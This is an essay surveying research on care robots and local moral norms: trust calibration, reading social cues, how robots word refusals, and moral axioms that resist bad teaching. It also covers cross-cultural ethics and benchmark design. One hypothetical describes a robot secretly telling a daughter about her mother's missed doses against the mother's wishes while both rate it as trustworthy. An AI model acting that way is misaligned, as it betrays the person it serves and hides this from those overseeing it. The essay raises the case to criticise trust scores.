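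Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested whether interactively teaching a robot also causes the teacher to trust it more. They found that it restores and builds trust even when the robot learns imperfectly.

A nurse who has corrected a robot and seen it improve has a reason to expect it to learn from the next correction too. But she may overrate what it has learned, because she remembers what she taught it and hasn't seen how it handles situations she never thought to teach. If the care home surveys only the staff who trained the robot, it will probably get overly favorable answers. The night staff, who first met the robot after its training, are a better check on its behavior.

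### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known evidence that people trust robots too much comes from a staged fire, which Paul Robinette and four colleagues reported in 2016 in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

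While the volunteer sat behind the closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and was using its white arms to point towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had earlier guided half of them badly. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow were therefore all among the 16 people outside the main experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that people stopped following only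 when the robot made errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people went towards a dark room blocked by furniture when the robot pointed to it.

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable. A robot labelled as an emergency guide might have information about where the fire is, and one that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting could still have a sound evacuation plan. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but few volunteers were tested with it. The researchers also offered explanations that have little to do with trust. The volunteers may have realised there was no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study.

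These explanations weaken the claim that people believed in the robot, but the result is just as worrying for a care home, where residents may also follow a robot out of politeness or because they think the staff want them to. The experiment also suggests that measured trust may depend on how realistic the test is. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A resident who says on a questionnaire that she would ignore a faulty robot may still follow it in an emergency.

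### Being trusted and deserving trust

Malle and Ullman call their questionnaire a measure of "perceived trustworthiness". Whether a robot deserves trust depends instead on how often it is right, what it does with what it hears, and how it behaves when nobody is watching. A definition of overtrust quoted by the roboticist Jin Xu includes accepting a risk in the mistaken belief that a robot can do something. A person can also trust a robot too little and, for example, ignore a correct warning about her tablets.

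The aim is then to match trust to what the robot can do, which researchers call calibration. The match has to hold in each situation, not just on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's record of who has taken their tablets is right 95% of the time when residents sit in their usual places and 60% of the time when they have swapped seats. A nurse who accepts the record 95% of the time in both situations trusts it about the right amount when residents are in their usual places, but far too much when they have swapped. She needs to know when the robot is likely to fail, which an overall trust score doesn't show. Penn State's *CAREER*, a research project on evacuation robots, aims to have the robot help people judge how far to trust it.

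People can check a robot's performance against a record, such as a count of the tablets. Moral trustworthiness is harder to check because people first have to agree on what the robot should have done. Its appearance can also mislead them. *Overtrusting robots* points out that the human-likeness of some robots invites a different kind of trust from the kind people place in a robot arm in a car factory. Residents may tell a robot with a kind voice things they would never type into a machine, even though the voice doesn't change its rules on passing information to relatives.

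### What a frown can tell a robot

People also react to a robot in the moment by looking away, stepping back, speaking more sharply or scolding it. These cues arrive sooner than survey answers and come from the person the robot has just affected, but they have many causes. A resident who turns her head away when the robot mentions her medication may be embarrassed, in pain, hard of hearing or distracted by something outside.

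A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that the robot breaks a norm in 10% of its encounters, and that residents turn away in 60% of those encounters and in 20% of the others. When a resident turns away, the probability that the robot has broken a norm is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

The cue is informative, since it raises the probability that the robot has broken a norm from 10% to 25%, but three times out of four when the cue appears, the robot has done nothing wrong. If the robot abandoned what it was doing every time it saw the cue, it would unlearn much acceptable behaviour. If another group of residents is more reserved and turns away in only 25% of the encounters in which the robot breaks a norm, the same cue raises the probability to just 12%. A robot tuned to the first group would mistake the second group's restraint for approval.

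Social cues do seem to differ between cultures. In their review *Human-robot dynamics*, Boch and Thomas write that cultures that stress independence tend to favour explicit communication, while those that stress interdependence rely more on implicit communication. They add that the meaning of gestures varies too, and describe an experiment in which people recognised a robot's emotions better when its face followed the conventions of their own culture. Robots may well have similar difficulty reading human faces that follow unfamiliar conventions. But these cultural differences are averages, so the robot would still have to learn how each resident shows annoyance.

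Even a clear sign of disapproval may be unfair. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that blame and resentment often keep less powerful groups subordinate instead of tracking wrongdoing. They cite a study in which men liked robots that rejected morally questionable commands if the robots were male, but not if they were female. A robot with a female voice that learned from these men's reactions would learn to comply with such commands.

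The problem affects every refusal to some degree. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, define a social action as one that threatens or affirms somebody's "face". In the study of politeness, face is the positive self-image that a person wants others to uphold, including the wish to be respected and to be left free to act. A robot that refuses an order threatens both, so the person who gave the order may well frown whether or not the refusal was right. If frowns count as penalties, a robot that refuses to help a grandson get into a sleeping resident's purse receives a penalty from him and no signal from the resident.

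### How a robot should say no

A robot's own cues affect how people interpret its refusals. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked which reasons a robot should give for refusing a command that is both wrong and beyond its abilities. If the robot says only that it is too weak, people may conclude that it would otherwise have obeyed, and if it says only that the act is wrong, they may conclude that it was able to carry out the command.

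The researchers showed 97 Americans videos of a Nao robot standing between one person who was awake and one who was asleep. The person who was awake told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants knew in advance that pushing was somewhat difficult for the robot and throwing was nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations. For each one, they watched four possible refusals and chose the best.

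| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong | 132 | 45% |
| The act is wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 | 7% |

Nearly nine choices in ten included the moral reason. The split between the two most popular refusals hardly changed with what was in the cup or how hard the movement was. Some participants who wanted only the moral reason thought the robot's aim should not decide whether it throws liquid at people. Some who wanted both reasons hoped the person would then stop insisting.

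This is good evidence that onlookers want a robot to say that an act is wrong, at least when nearly everybody agrees. Participants rated even the command with the empty cup at 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. A daughter who asks about her mother's tablets is not doing anything so plainly wrong, and a robot that told her it was wrong to ask might offend her for no reason. The robot also didn't refuse any of the participants themselves.

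The wording of a robot's answer matters as well as the reason. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 200 participants, repeating one that Mott and others had first run with 31 students. Two people, Sam and Riley, work on a circuit with a robot that keeps their score and hands out their pay codes. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to tamper with the pay codes, help him cheat, join in bullying Sam or play a prank on Sam. The robot answers in one of four styles from politeness theory. Each participant watched four videos of about ten seconds each, which together covered every request and every style once, and rated the robot's answers from 1 to 7.

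| Style | How the robot speaks | Harshness | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | Plainly and directly | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Negative politeness | Directly and formally, with apologies and references to rules | 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Positive politeness | Indirectly and informally, as one of the group | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Off-record | By hints and generalities | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

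People preferred the two direct styles. One participant complained that Riley could not have known from some of the answers whether the robot meant yes or no. This matters to anyone who wants to copy human manners into a robot, because people often soften a rebuke with hints and informal language.

Mott and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, which they call bounded proportionality: a robot should match the severity of its answer to the severity of the request, but only within the direct styles. Their results support the preference for direct speech much better than they support the matching. Participants rated tampering with pay codes as far more wrong than the prank (6.5 against 3.6), but the evidence suggested that the style they judged most proportionate or most effective did not depend on the request. The researchers say that their four requests may have covered too narrow a range.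 The effectiveness ratings also measure only whether onlookers expected the answer to work, since the experiment did not test whether anyone behaved better afterwards.

Of the 200 participants, 188 were North American, so the results are weak evidence about places where people consider a direct refusal rude. Several participants wanted to know more before judging the robot, such as whether it had authority over the team, whether Riley had done this before and whether the robot would report him. A care robot that says "I can't help with that, because it would break her confidence" will sound different to a nurse who knows the manager reads its log.

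### Robots change the people who judge them

Robots also influence the people whose standards they try to meet. Hanson and colleagues cite earlier work by Jackson and Williams, which found that a robot can unintentionally weaken people's moral norms by asking a clarification question. Suppose the grandson tells the robot to fetch his grandmother's purse, and the robot asks whether he means the brown one or the black one. The robot has not agreed to do it, but its question implies that fetching a purse is an option. The grandson may then think his request was a less serious wrong than he had supposed.

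An engineer could easily build such a robot by accident, because it seems natural for a program to work out what a command means before it considers whether to obey. Hanson and colleagues conclude from later work by Jackson and Williams that the robot must have the moral information before it asks its question. If every purse in the room belongs to the grandmother, the robot can refuse without knowing which one he wants.

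Groups of robots can also exert pressure. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots, while adults did not. But a misleading question works differently from group pressure, so adults who resist a group of robots might still be influenced by one robot's question. Homes and schools also contain people who may be easier to sway than the average adult in an experiment. Stedtler and Leventi mention evidence that the way people treat robots carries over to the way they then treat other people, so a robot's influence may reach people who never talk to it.

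Local approval can therefore change over time. In the invented survey of the care home, 38 of 50 people said that most others would object if the robot named a resident's medicine at lunch. Suppose that a faulty robot names medicines anyway for a year, and the number falls to 20. A designer who used the new result to update the norm base would weaken the prohibition, and the robot would name medicines more freely. But the residents may have decided on reflection that they don't mind, or they may have grown tired of objecting, or each may have concluded from the others' silence that nobody else objects. The littering experiments give a reason to suspect the last explanation, since visitors were influenced by what others had apparently done.

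The home can partly tell these apart. It can keep the first survey, made before the robot arrived, and compare how opinion has changed since then with how it has changed in a similar home without a robot. It can also ask people separately what they mind and what they think others mind. If opinion has shifted only where the robot works, the robot is probably part of the cause. Whether such a shift wrongs the residents is a separate ethical question, but the designers should not count it as evidence that the robot was right from the start.

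### Trust and cues in a standard

A standard for care robots could still use people's reactions, mainly to decide what to investigate. If moral trust drops after a software update while trust in the robot's abilities holds steady, investigators should start with what the robot has been saying and to whom. When a resident frowns, the robot can ask about it instead of treating the frown as a penalty. It might ask her later, in private, whether it should have kept quiet at lunch, which gives her a chance to say that she was frowning because of a toothache. A standard could also require manufacturers to compare how much people rely on a robot in each situation with how often it is right, and to observe people in drills as well as surveying them.

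A minimum trust score would be a poor requirement, because manufacturers could meet it with a friendlier face or a well-phrased justification without changing the robot's decisions. Hanson and colleagues describe a study by Malle and Elizabeth Phillips in which robots in moral dilemmas kept people's trust better when they justified their choice by citing a norm than when they correctly explained what caused it. Such justifications are worth having if they are true, but false ones would produce the same trust score.

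The score also doesn't reflect wrongs that people don't know about. Suppose the robot tells the daughter about every dose her mother misses, against the mother's wishes. The daughter finds the robot candid and considerate, and the mother, who doesn't know about these conversations, finds it discreet. Both give it top marks for moral trust, and only someone who reads the robot's log would discover what it has done.

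## When should a robot not follow local norms?

A care home could learn the local norms very well by surveying its residents, families and staff, correcting the robot in the training game, and watching how people react to it. But even if the home learns that most people there expect the robot to tell a daughter when her mother has missed a dose, it still has to decide whether the robot should tell her.

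### From "people expect it" to "the robot ought to do it"

In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, the computer scientist Taylor Olson (2025) distinguishes descriptive ethics, the scientific study of a population's norms, from prescriptive ethics, which tries to determine what one should do. A survey belongs to descriptive ethics, but it is easy to slip from describing norms to prescribing them. For example, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* begins with the claim that no human community can exist without norms, and concludes that robots entering human societies "must therefore behave in norm-conforming ways". Even if the claim is true, it shows only that a community needs some norms. The community may not need all of its norms, and it would probably survive if one member ignored a few of them.

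The argument about the missed dose has the same gap:

1. Most people in this home expect the robot to tell relatives about missed doses.
2. A robot ought to do whatever most people around it expect.
3. Therefore, the robot ought to tell relatives about missed doses.

The conclusion depends on the second step, which is false because it would require a robot to use racial slurs wherever most people expected it to.

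A weaker and more plausible premise is that people's expectations give a robot a reason to follow a norm, though other reasons can outweigh this one. Expectations matter because people may be relying on the robot to follow the norm. The norm may also reflect experience that an outsider lacks, and following it respects people's right to run their own home. But these reasons don't apply to every norm. Sometimes nobody relies on the norm any longer, the danger it guarded against has passed, or the people who made it are not the ones who have to live with it.

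### Seven troubles

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) lists ways a robot can follow norms and still behave badly. Its robot examples are mostly hypothetical, but the paper draws on research about norms among people.

**Norm bias** can arise when the people who choose a robot's norms don't notice that other groups have different ones. A western European company might build a receptionist robot that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, because people there expect to see faces at work. Coggins and Steinert say this would offend Muslim women who wear a hijab. A company could realistically make this mistake, though the example better fits women who wear a face veil, because a hijab usually leaves the face uncovered.

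A robot can be paternalistic by imposing norms that somebody else chose for people's own good. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. They argue that adults are entitled to swear because it harms nobody. A medical robot that orders patients to lose weight without consulting them would be a more serious case.

Letting users vote on a robot's norms can lead to a **tyranny of the majority**. If 51% want a norm that 49% reject, almost half of them will find the robot's behavior inappropriate. A larger majority does not solve the problem. White Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, and a robot that learned its norms from a vote among them would have helped enforce it.

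In cases of pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but think that others support it, as with the drinking norm at Princeton. A robot that follows such a norm makes it look more popular than it is. Coggins and Steinert cite Bicchieri's finding that some parents hit their children mainly because they fear that other parents will think they are weak or uncaring if they don't.

People can openly reject a norm but keep following it out of habit. A company's staff might sincerely want equal treatment for women and still recommend a masculine voice for the robot that gives orders and a feminine one for the robot that helps people. If the designers gave the robot that gives orders a feminine voice instead, some of the staff might find it irritating without knowing why.

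**Outdated norms.** In early 2020, people in Europe stopped shaking hands within weeks. A robot that kept offering its hand would have been dangerous. Such changes are hard for a robot to keep up with because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. Office workers who copied Steve Jobs's casual clothes would once have seemed badly dressed. A robot that ignores the first people to change helps preserve an outdated norm, but one that copies them too soon breaks a norm that everyone else still holds.

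Even a robot with a perfect bedside manner changes the norms around it. If it behaves like a nurse but can't give out medicine, patients have to learn not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for long. The robot may also make it normal for machines to provide care. Coggins and Steinert think people have good reasons to resist this, because a machine can't care about anyone.

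Most of these problems also affect robots that don't learn local norms. A manufacturer could write the swearing rule into a fixed code, where it would be just as paternalistic, and a fixed code would go out of date faster than one the robot can revise. These problems are therefore a reason to examine norms before a robot follows them, but not to return to a single rulebook.

### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

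Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up on norm-following robots. They recommend that roboticists draw on political theory and social science, that robots update their norms, and that designers work with users, including members of marginalised groups. They add that technical changes alone can't solve many of the problems. The table applies their suggestions to each trouble.

| Trouble | Remedy | What remains |
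|---|---|---|
| Norm bias | Include marginalised groups in the design | Groups that nobody thought to invite |
| Paternalism | Let users help choose the norms | Users who arrive later or who disagree |
| Tyranny of the majority | Make sure that minorities are heard | The majority can hear them and still outvote them |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Ask whether people really endorse a norm | People may hide their views in a group discussion |
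| Paths of least resistance | Use research on how communities abandon norms | People may not notice their own habits |
| Outdated norms | Retrain the robot on current sources | The robot may still change too early or too late |
| Norm change caused by the robot | Update the robot's norms | The robot adopts the change that it caused |

Pluralistic ignorance is probably the easiest of these to deal with, but the focus groups that Coggins and Steinert suggest are a poor way to do it. People who are afraid to disagree with their neighbours will be afraid in a focus group too. Asking Bicchieri's separate questions in private should work better.

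Updating a robot to match local norms is questionable when the robot itself changed those norms, because residents who no longer object to a faulty robot may just be tired of objecting.

None of these remedies helps when a community sincerely holds a bad norm. Suppose everyone involved in the design, including the people the norm harms, believes that women should not question their husbands' decisions about treatment. Nobody is hiding a view or acting out of habit, and there is no dissenting minority to include. If a robot should refuse to follow this norm, the reason must come from outside the community's present opinions.

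### A learner that depends on its teachers

Olson's earlier paper, *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022), makes this objection to every system that only learns norms. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. Within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism, and Microsoft took it down the same day. Better teachers would have produced a better chatbot, but Olson argues that it would still have been good only by luck. He calls this "epistemic luck", a term for arriving at a true belief by chance.

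Olson's remedy is to combine learned norms with a small set of moral axioms that learning can't override. When people teach the robot a norm, it tries to derive the norm from an axiom or from another norm it has already derived. Olson calls this the "norm grounding problem". A norm counts as knowledge if the robot can correctly derive it from the axioms, and as a belief if the robot knows it only from what people say or do. The robot can't derive conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, from the axioms, so it learns them from the people around it. If a norm contradicts an axiom, the robot remembers that people hold the norm but doesn't adopt it.

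Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a program of this kind with five axioms. Four of them prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth requires helping others. One of the program's rules is that if an act is prohibited, every more specific version of it is prohibited too. The program could therefore reason as follows:

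1. Harming an agent is prohibited.
2. A dog is an agent.
3. Kicking an agent is a way of harming it.
4. Therefore, kicking a dog is prohibited.

The program still concludes that kicking dogs is bad, however often people tell it that kicking dogs is good. In a care home, staff might teach a robot to withhold dessert from residents who complain. The robot could register that the staff expect this but reject the norm because withholding food hinders access to resources.

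To test the program, Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of transgressions from psychological studies, 40 moral and 93 conventional, and reversed their labels. In this "Inverted World", people are obliged to hit each other and to eat with their fingers. They trained one version with the axioms and one without. They conclude that the axioms made the program less vulnerable to bad teaching without stopping it from learning conventions. A program with axioms could learn from the Inverted World to eat with its fingers and still judge that hitting people is wrong.

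The test can't show that the five axioms are correct, because Olson and Forbus changed an act's label to match their axioms whenever the original studies disagreed about whether it was moral or conventional. Two communities would also be most likely to disagree about these acts.

The axioms also protect less than they seem to. Telling the program that kicking dogs is good has no effect, but getting it to accept that dogs are not agents would remove the second step of its reasoning. A robot in a home would learn many of its facts from the same people who teach it norms. If they taught it that confused residents don't mind being shouted at, it might no longer classify shouting at them as harm. The axioms can also conflict, and the list doesn't rank them. For example, making a resident take her tablets may help her, but it hinders her freedom.

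Olson considers the objection that the engineers who choose the axioms are playing God, since the system accepts the axioms only because they put them there. He takes this seriously and replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society. But somebody still has to decide what counts as harm or unfairness, and those decisions will reflect a society's views. Under his proposal, a robot's ethics still depend on luck, but on who its engineers happen to be rather than who happens to teach it. This is still an improvement, because outsiders can read five principles and argue about them, which they can't do with everything a robot has picked up from thousands of conversations.

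### Why different norms don't prove relativism

Olson's axioms are supposed to hold in every community. Some people would say that no such principles exist, because communities disagree too much about morality. They would conclude from this disagreement that an act is right wherever local norms approve of it.

Moral disagreement between communities doesn't show that each community's norms are right for its members. People once disagreed about whether bad air causes cholera, and it didn't cause cholera even where people believed it did. A relativist can answer that morality is different because there is no moral fact for anyone to be wrong about. That may be true, but a survey of norms can't establish it, because it is a claim about the nature of morality. For the same reason, agreement between communities wouldn't prove that a shared norm is right.

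Another problem with relativism is that if the majority's norms determine what is right, Americans who opposed segregation were wrong until enough people agreed with them. A robot built on this view could never be right to reject a norm that most people around it accepted.

Designers can take culture seriously without accepting relativism, as the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2022) does in *The Ubuntu Robot*. He applies Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word depends on how people use it in shared activities to robots. A robot that serves coffee has to follow the local customs for doing so, or people will think it is bad at its job. It might also introduce a new custom. Coeckelbergh thinks such changes can be worthwhile, and that robots can help people reflect on their own culture.

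Ubuntu is an umbrella term for African values and practices based on the idea that a person is part of a community. The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti put it this way: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." According to Coeckelbergh, designers in the West usually start from an individual's needs and wishes, for example by building a robot to keep a lonely person company. Even if it had the same hardware, a robot in an Ubuntu community would have a role in the group, take its goals from the group, and support a person as a member of the community. People there might reject a companion robot because they expect to find company among their neighbours.

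Coeckelbergh says his approach does not mean "anything goes". He accepts as a matter of fact that ethical practices differ, but rejects the view that each society's norms determine what is right in it. He says people should evaluate the changes a robot brings, and suggests they could do this as a particular community or through abstract moral philosophy. He also warns Western readers against treating Ubuntu as uniform or romanticising it, and wants people from Ubuntu cultures to have a say in how a robot interprets it.

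Coeckelbergh's approach helps designers notice their assumptions. A designer who asks only what the mother wants has assumed that the missed dose is her business and not her family's. But he doesn't say whose evaluation should prevail if the philosophers and the community disagree, or what the robot should do for a member who wants something different from the group. A caring community might well make room for such a member, but if it didn't, a robot that takes its goals only from the group would have no reason to do so either.

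### Three ways to limit adaptation

Designers who want a robot to adapt without following every norm need a limit and a justification for it.

One option is a fixed core based on human rights. The engineers' association IEEE recommends this in *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on autonomous and intelligent systems, or "A/IS". According to the passages quoted in *A/IS culture and context*, a universal set of norms for all machines is not realistic, so designers should identify the norms of each community, even one as small as a nursing home. Human rights limit which of these norms the machine may adopt. The guidance also says designers must consult vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one, and a community may have to be persuaded to accept a machine that puts humanitarian principles above racist or sexist local practices.

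Using human rights to decide which local norms a robot should reject has a practical advantage, because the rights are already written in documents that many governments have signed. The main difficulty is that rights are general and can conflict. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and family life in the same article, so in a dispute between a mother and her daughter, the mother could appeal to private life and the daughter to family life. Human rights clearly rule out some norms, such as one that lets staff lock residents in their rooms as a punishment. They settle fewer disputes where each side has a reasonable claim, and a court or manufacturer has to interpret them.

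Another option is to use only principles that people with different moral views can all accept. A Catholic, a Buddhist and a utilitarian might each have a different reason to agree that a robot must not deceive residents, so none of them has to accept another's philosophy. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI in general, similarly proposes a minimum set of properties that a system must not violate, with plenty of room for different values beyond that. However, it describes this minimum as objective, so its justification doesn't depend only on agreement.

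People may agree on the wording of a shared principle but not on its meaning. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *Societal and technological progress* that fairness can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. They use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" principles, which supposedly apply everywhere, and the "thick" morality of a particular culture, and argue that anyone who writes down a thin principle brings in assumptions from their own culture. They add that people usually can't tell which of their own rules other cultures would accept, because their community punishes breaches of important and arbitrary rules in the same way.

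This objection is convincing for broad principles such as fairness, but less so for specific prohibitions. People who disagree about what fairness requires can agree that a robot must not hit a resident to make her eat. Even if people can't tell which of their own rules other societies share, researchers can find out by comparing societies, as Eriksson and his colleagues did with everyday norms. So a list of shared prohibitions may be possible, but it would be short and wouldn't cover most disputes in a care home.

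Leibo and colleagues prefer to do without a common foundation. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the axiom, the aim is to help people live together while they continue to disagree. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), describes appropriateness as socially constructed and defines it as what guides people by prescribing and prohibiting conduct, dress and speech.

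They propose four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: the system gets rich information about where it is, who is present and what is going on.
- Community customisation: communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: several overlapping authorities, from users and developers to regulators, share the decisions.

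Leibo and colleagues deny that this is relativism. They say that although norms vary, researchers can still rigorously study which methods of learning and resolving conflict hold a diverse society together. They would also have the company that provides the underlying model maintain basic safety guardrails. And they accept widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, although they regard these as principles people defend for practical reasons, not as timeless truths. In practice, their robot would also have something like a fixed core, but they would justify it differently.

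The justification matters because an arrangement can be stable but unjust. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that stability can come from coercion, inertia or the self-interest of powerful people. Residents depend on the staff for food and medicine, so they have little power to negotiate. If they stop complaining about a robot that reports on them, the conflict has ended only because they have lost. Polycentric governance helps a little, since a resident can appeal to a regulator outside the home. But the regulator needs a reason to take her side against a settled and peaceful arrangement, and the obvious reason is that it wrongs her.

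A fixed core of human rights seems the best of the three for protecting people with little power, because it doesn't depend on their ability to bargain or on everyone else's agreement. Negotiation suits the many questions the core leaves open. It would also be a sensible way to revise the core, as long as the people in one home can't do this on their own.

### Who decides in the care home?

Suppose the residents, staff and families in a home want different things from the robot when someone misses a dose. The three groups are the same size, and each ranks three policies.

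| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Tell nobody | Tell the nurse | Tell the nurse and the family |
| Staff | Tell the nurse | Tell the nurse and the family | Tell nobody |
| Families | Tell the nurse and the family | Tell nobody | Tell the nurse |

The families would rather nobody knew than only the staff knew. If residents, staff and families vote on two policies at a time, "tell nobody" beats "tell the nurse" because residents and families prefer it. "Tell the nurse" beats "tell the nurse and the family" with the votes of residents and staff, and "tell the nurse and the family" beats "tell nobody" with the votes of staff and families. Each policy loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

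The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of modest fairness conditions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that attempts to set an AI's values through democratic representation face similar limits. Some methods can still be better than others, and clubs and parliaments manage with imperfect ones. But a proposal to "let the community decide" is incomplete until it specifies how to combine people's views.

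The home can avoid much of the problem by not choosing one policy for everybody. The robot can keep one resident's missed doses from her family and report another's, because the two decisions don't interfere. A vote is necessary only for what residents share, such as how loudly the robot speaks in the dining room or whether it may enter the lounge during prayers.

The limits on adaptation matter most when one resident disagrees with everyone else. Suppose that after a long meeting, the other residents have come to agree with the families, but the mother still objects. A robot might treat her as follows under each of the three approaches.

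| Approach | May the robot tell the daughter? | Can the mother refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights core | Only with the mother's consent, if her right to privacy takes priority | Yes, whatever the others have agreed |
| Shared principles | The principles don't settle it, but the robot may not lie to the daughter | Only if the home gives her that right |
| Negotiated appropriateness | Yes, if that is what the home has agreed | Only if the agreement allows it or an outside authority supports her |

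*Ethically Aligned Design* is less clear about when a robot should not follow local norms than its appeal to human rights suggests. The passages quoted in *A/IS culture and context* put a community's norms above an individual user's preferences. This gives the right result in their example, a racist user who wants the machine to insult certain groups. In the mother's case, it would let the majority give out her medical information, unless her right to privacy takes precedence over the community's norms.

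The two cases differ because the racist wants the robot to do something to other people, while the mother wants it not to do something to her. A resident should therefore be able to refuse what mainly concerns her own body, room and information. She could keep the robot out of her bedroom, stop it from touching her and forbid it to tell her relatives about her health. But she could not forbid it to speak to others in the lounge. Nor could she always stop it from telling the nurse about a missed dose, because the nurse is responsible for her treatment and may have to act quickly if the medicine is insulin.

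She must also be able to refuse in practice. If only the robot brings tablets in the evening, she can't keep it out of her room without missing her medicine, so someone else at the home must be able to bring them. The robot also mustn't reveal that she has refused. If it usually answers relatives but tells this daughter that it isn't allowed to, the daughter will guess there is something to hide. The robot could avoid this by referring all relatives to the nurse unless a resident has given permission.

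Requiring a resident's permission before the robot shares her health information leaves room for other ways of life. A resident who thinks that her health is her family's business can let the robot tell them everything and ask them to decide for her. A rule that families always hear everything would give her no such choice. But requiring permission isn't neutral, and it may look like a Western norm imposed on everyone. A family that has always shared such information may be hurt that the robot asks, and a resident may feel that giving permission in writing turns her children into outsiders.

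The procedures for changing the rules aren't neutral either. *A/IS culture and context* quotes the IEEE's recommendation that a system which detects a conflict of norms should consult outside evaluators and representatives of the community, such as a random sample of its members. Most of a random sample will usually belong to the majority, and the panel can't discuss the mother's case without learning what she wants to keep private. Its members may also disagree about what counts as a good decision. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which studies how language models respond to disagreement, observes that one person may see a revision as principled while another sees it as capitulation. The panel could split this way if the robot stops reporting to families after residents complain. The panel could still decide questions that people share, as long as it publishes its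 reasons and cannot overrule a resident on matters she has the right to refuse.

These arrangements work only for residents who can say what they want. Many people in care homes have dementia, and someone else eventually has to decide for them. The advance decisions that Jenkins and Draper suggest help only if staff ask residents while they can still decide. If nobody asked the mother, the person who speaks for her may be the same daughter she didn't want to know about her missed doses.

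## How can a robot's ethical behaviour be tested across cultures?

Somebody has to check that a robot stays within the limits designers place on its adaptation and otherwise follows local norms. A manufacturer can't watch every robot it sells, so it needs a test it can run before delivery and again after each software update.

### What a benchmark needs

An ethical benchmark is a fixed set of situations and a scoring rule for comparing machines' moral behaviour or judgement. To build one, researchers have to state which ability they are testing, choose situations that represent the robot's work, and decide how to turn its responses into a score. Suppose the ability is keeping residents' medical information private. The situations might include lunch in the dining room, a question from a resident's daughter in the corridor, and a phone call from someone who claims to be a doctor. The score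 could be the share of situations in which the robot reveals nothing without permission. A robot that never speaks would get full marks, so the researchers would also have to test whether it reminds residents to take their tablets.

In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan review existing tests and find no agreed standard. They would like machine ethics to have something like ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled photographs that helped researchers compare image-recognition programs. But people tend to disagree more about what a machine ought to do than about what a chair is. Dennis and colleagues describe four challenges that the benchmarks they examined have not met.

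The most basic requirement is to state which ability a benchmark tests. A machine may judge whether an act is wrong, compare several options or choose what to do, and doing one well doesn't guarantee doing the others well. Dennis and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose user asks it to make pornography from a photo of a former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgment when it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses. Tests of language models have mostly measured judgment, so a care robot could do very well on such a test and still read out the names of someone's tablets in front of other people at lunch.

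Researchers also have to specify who will act on the machine's answer. In one well-known example, Hal is diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die without it. Carla keeps some in her house, but he doesn't have permission to go in. A program that advises Hal may reasonably tell him to break in, but it doesn't follow that a robot should break into houses. A benchmark that mixes advice with action can't measure these two kinds of judgement separately.

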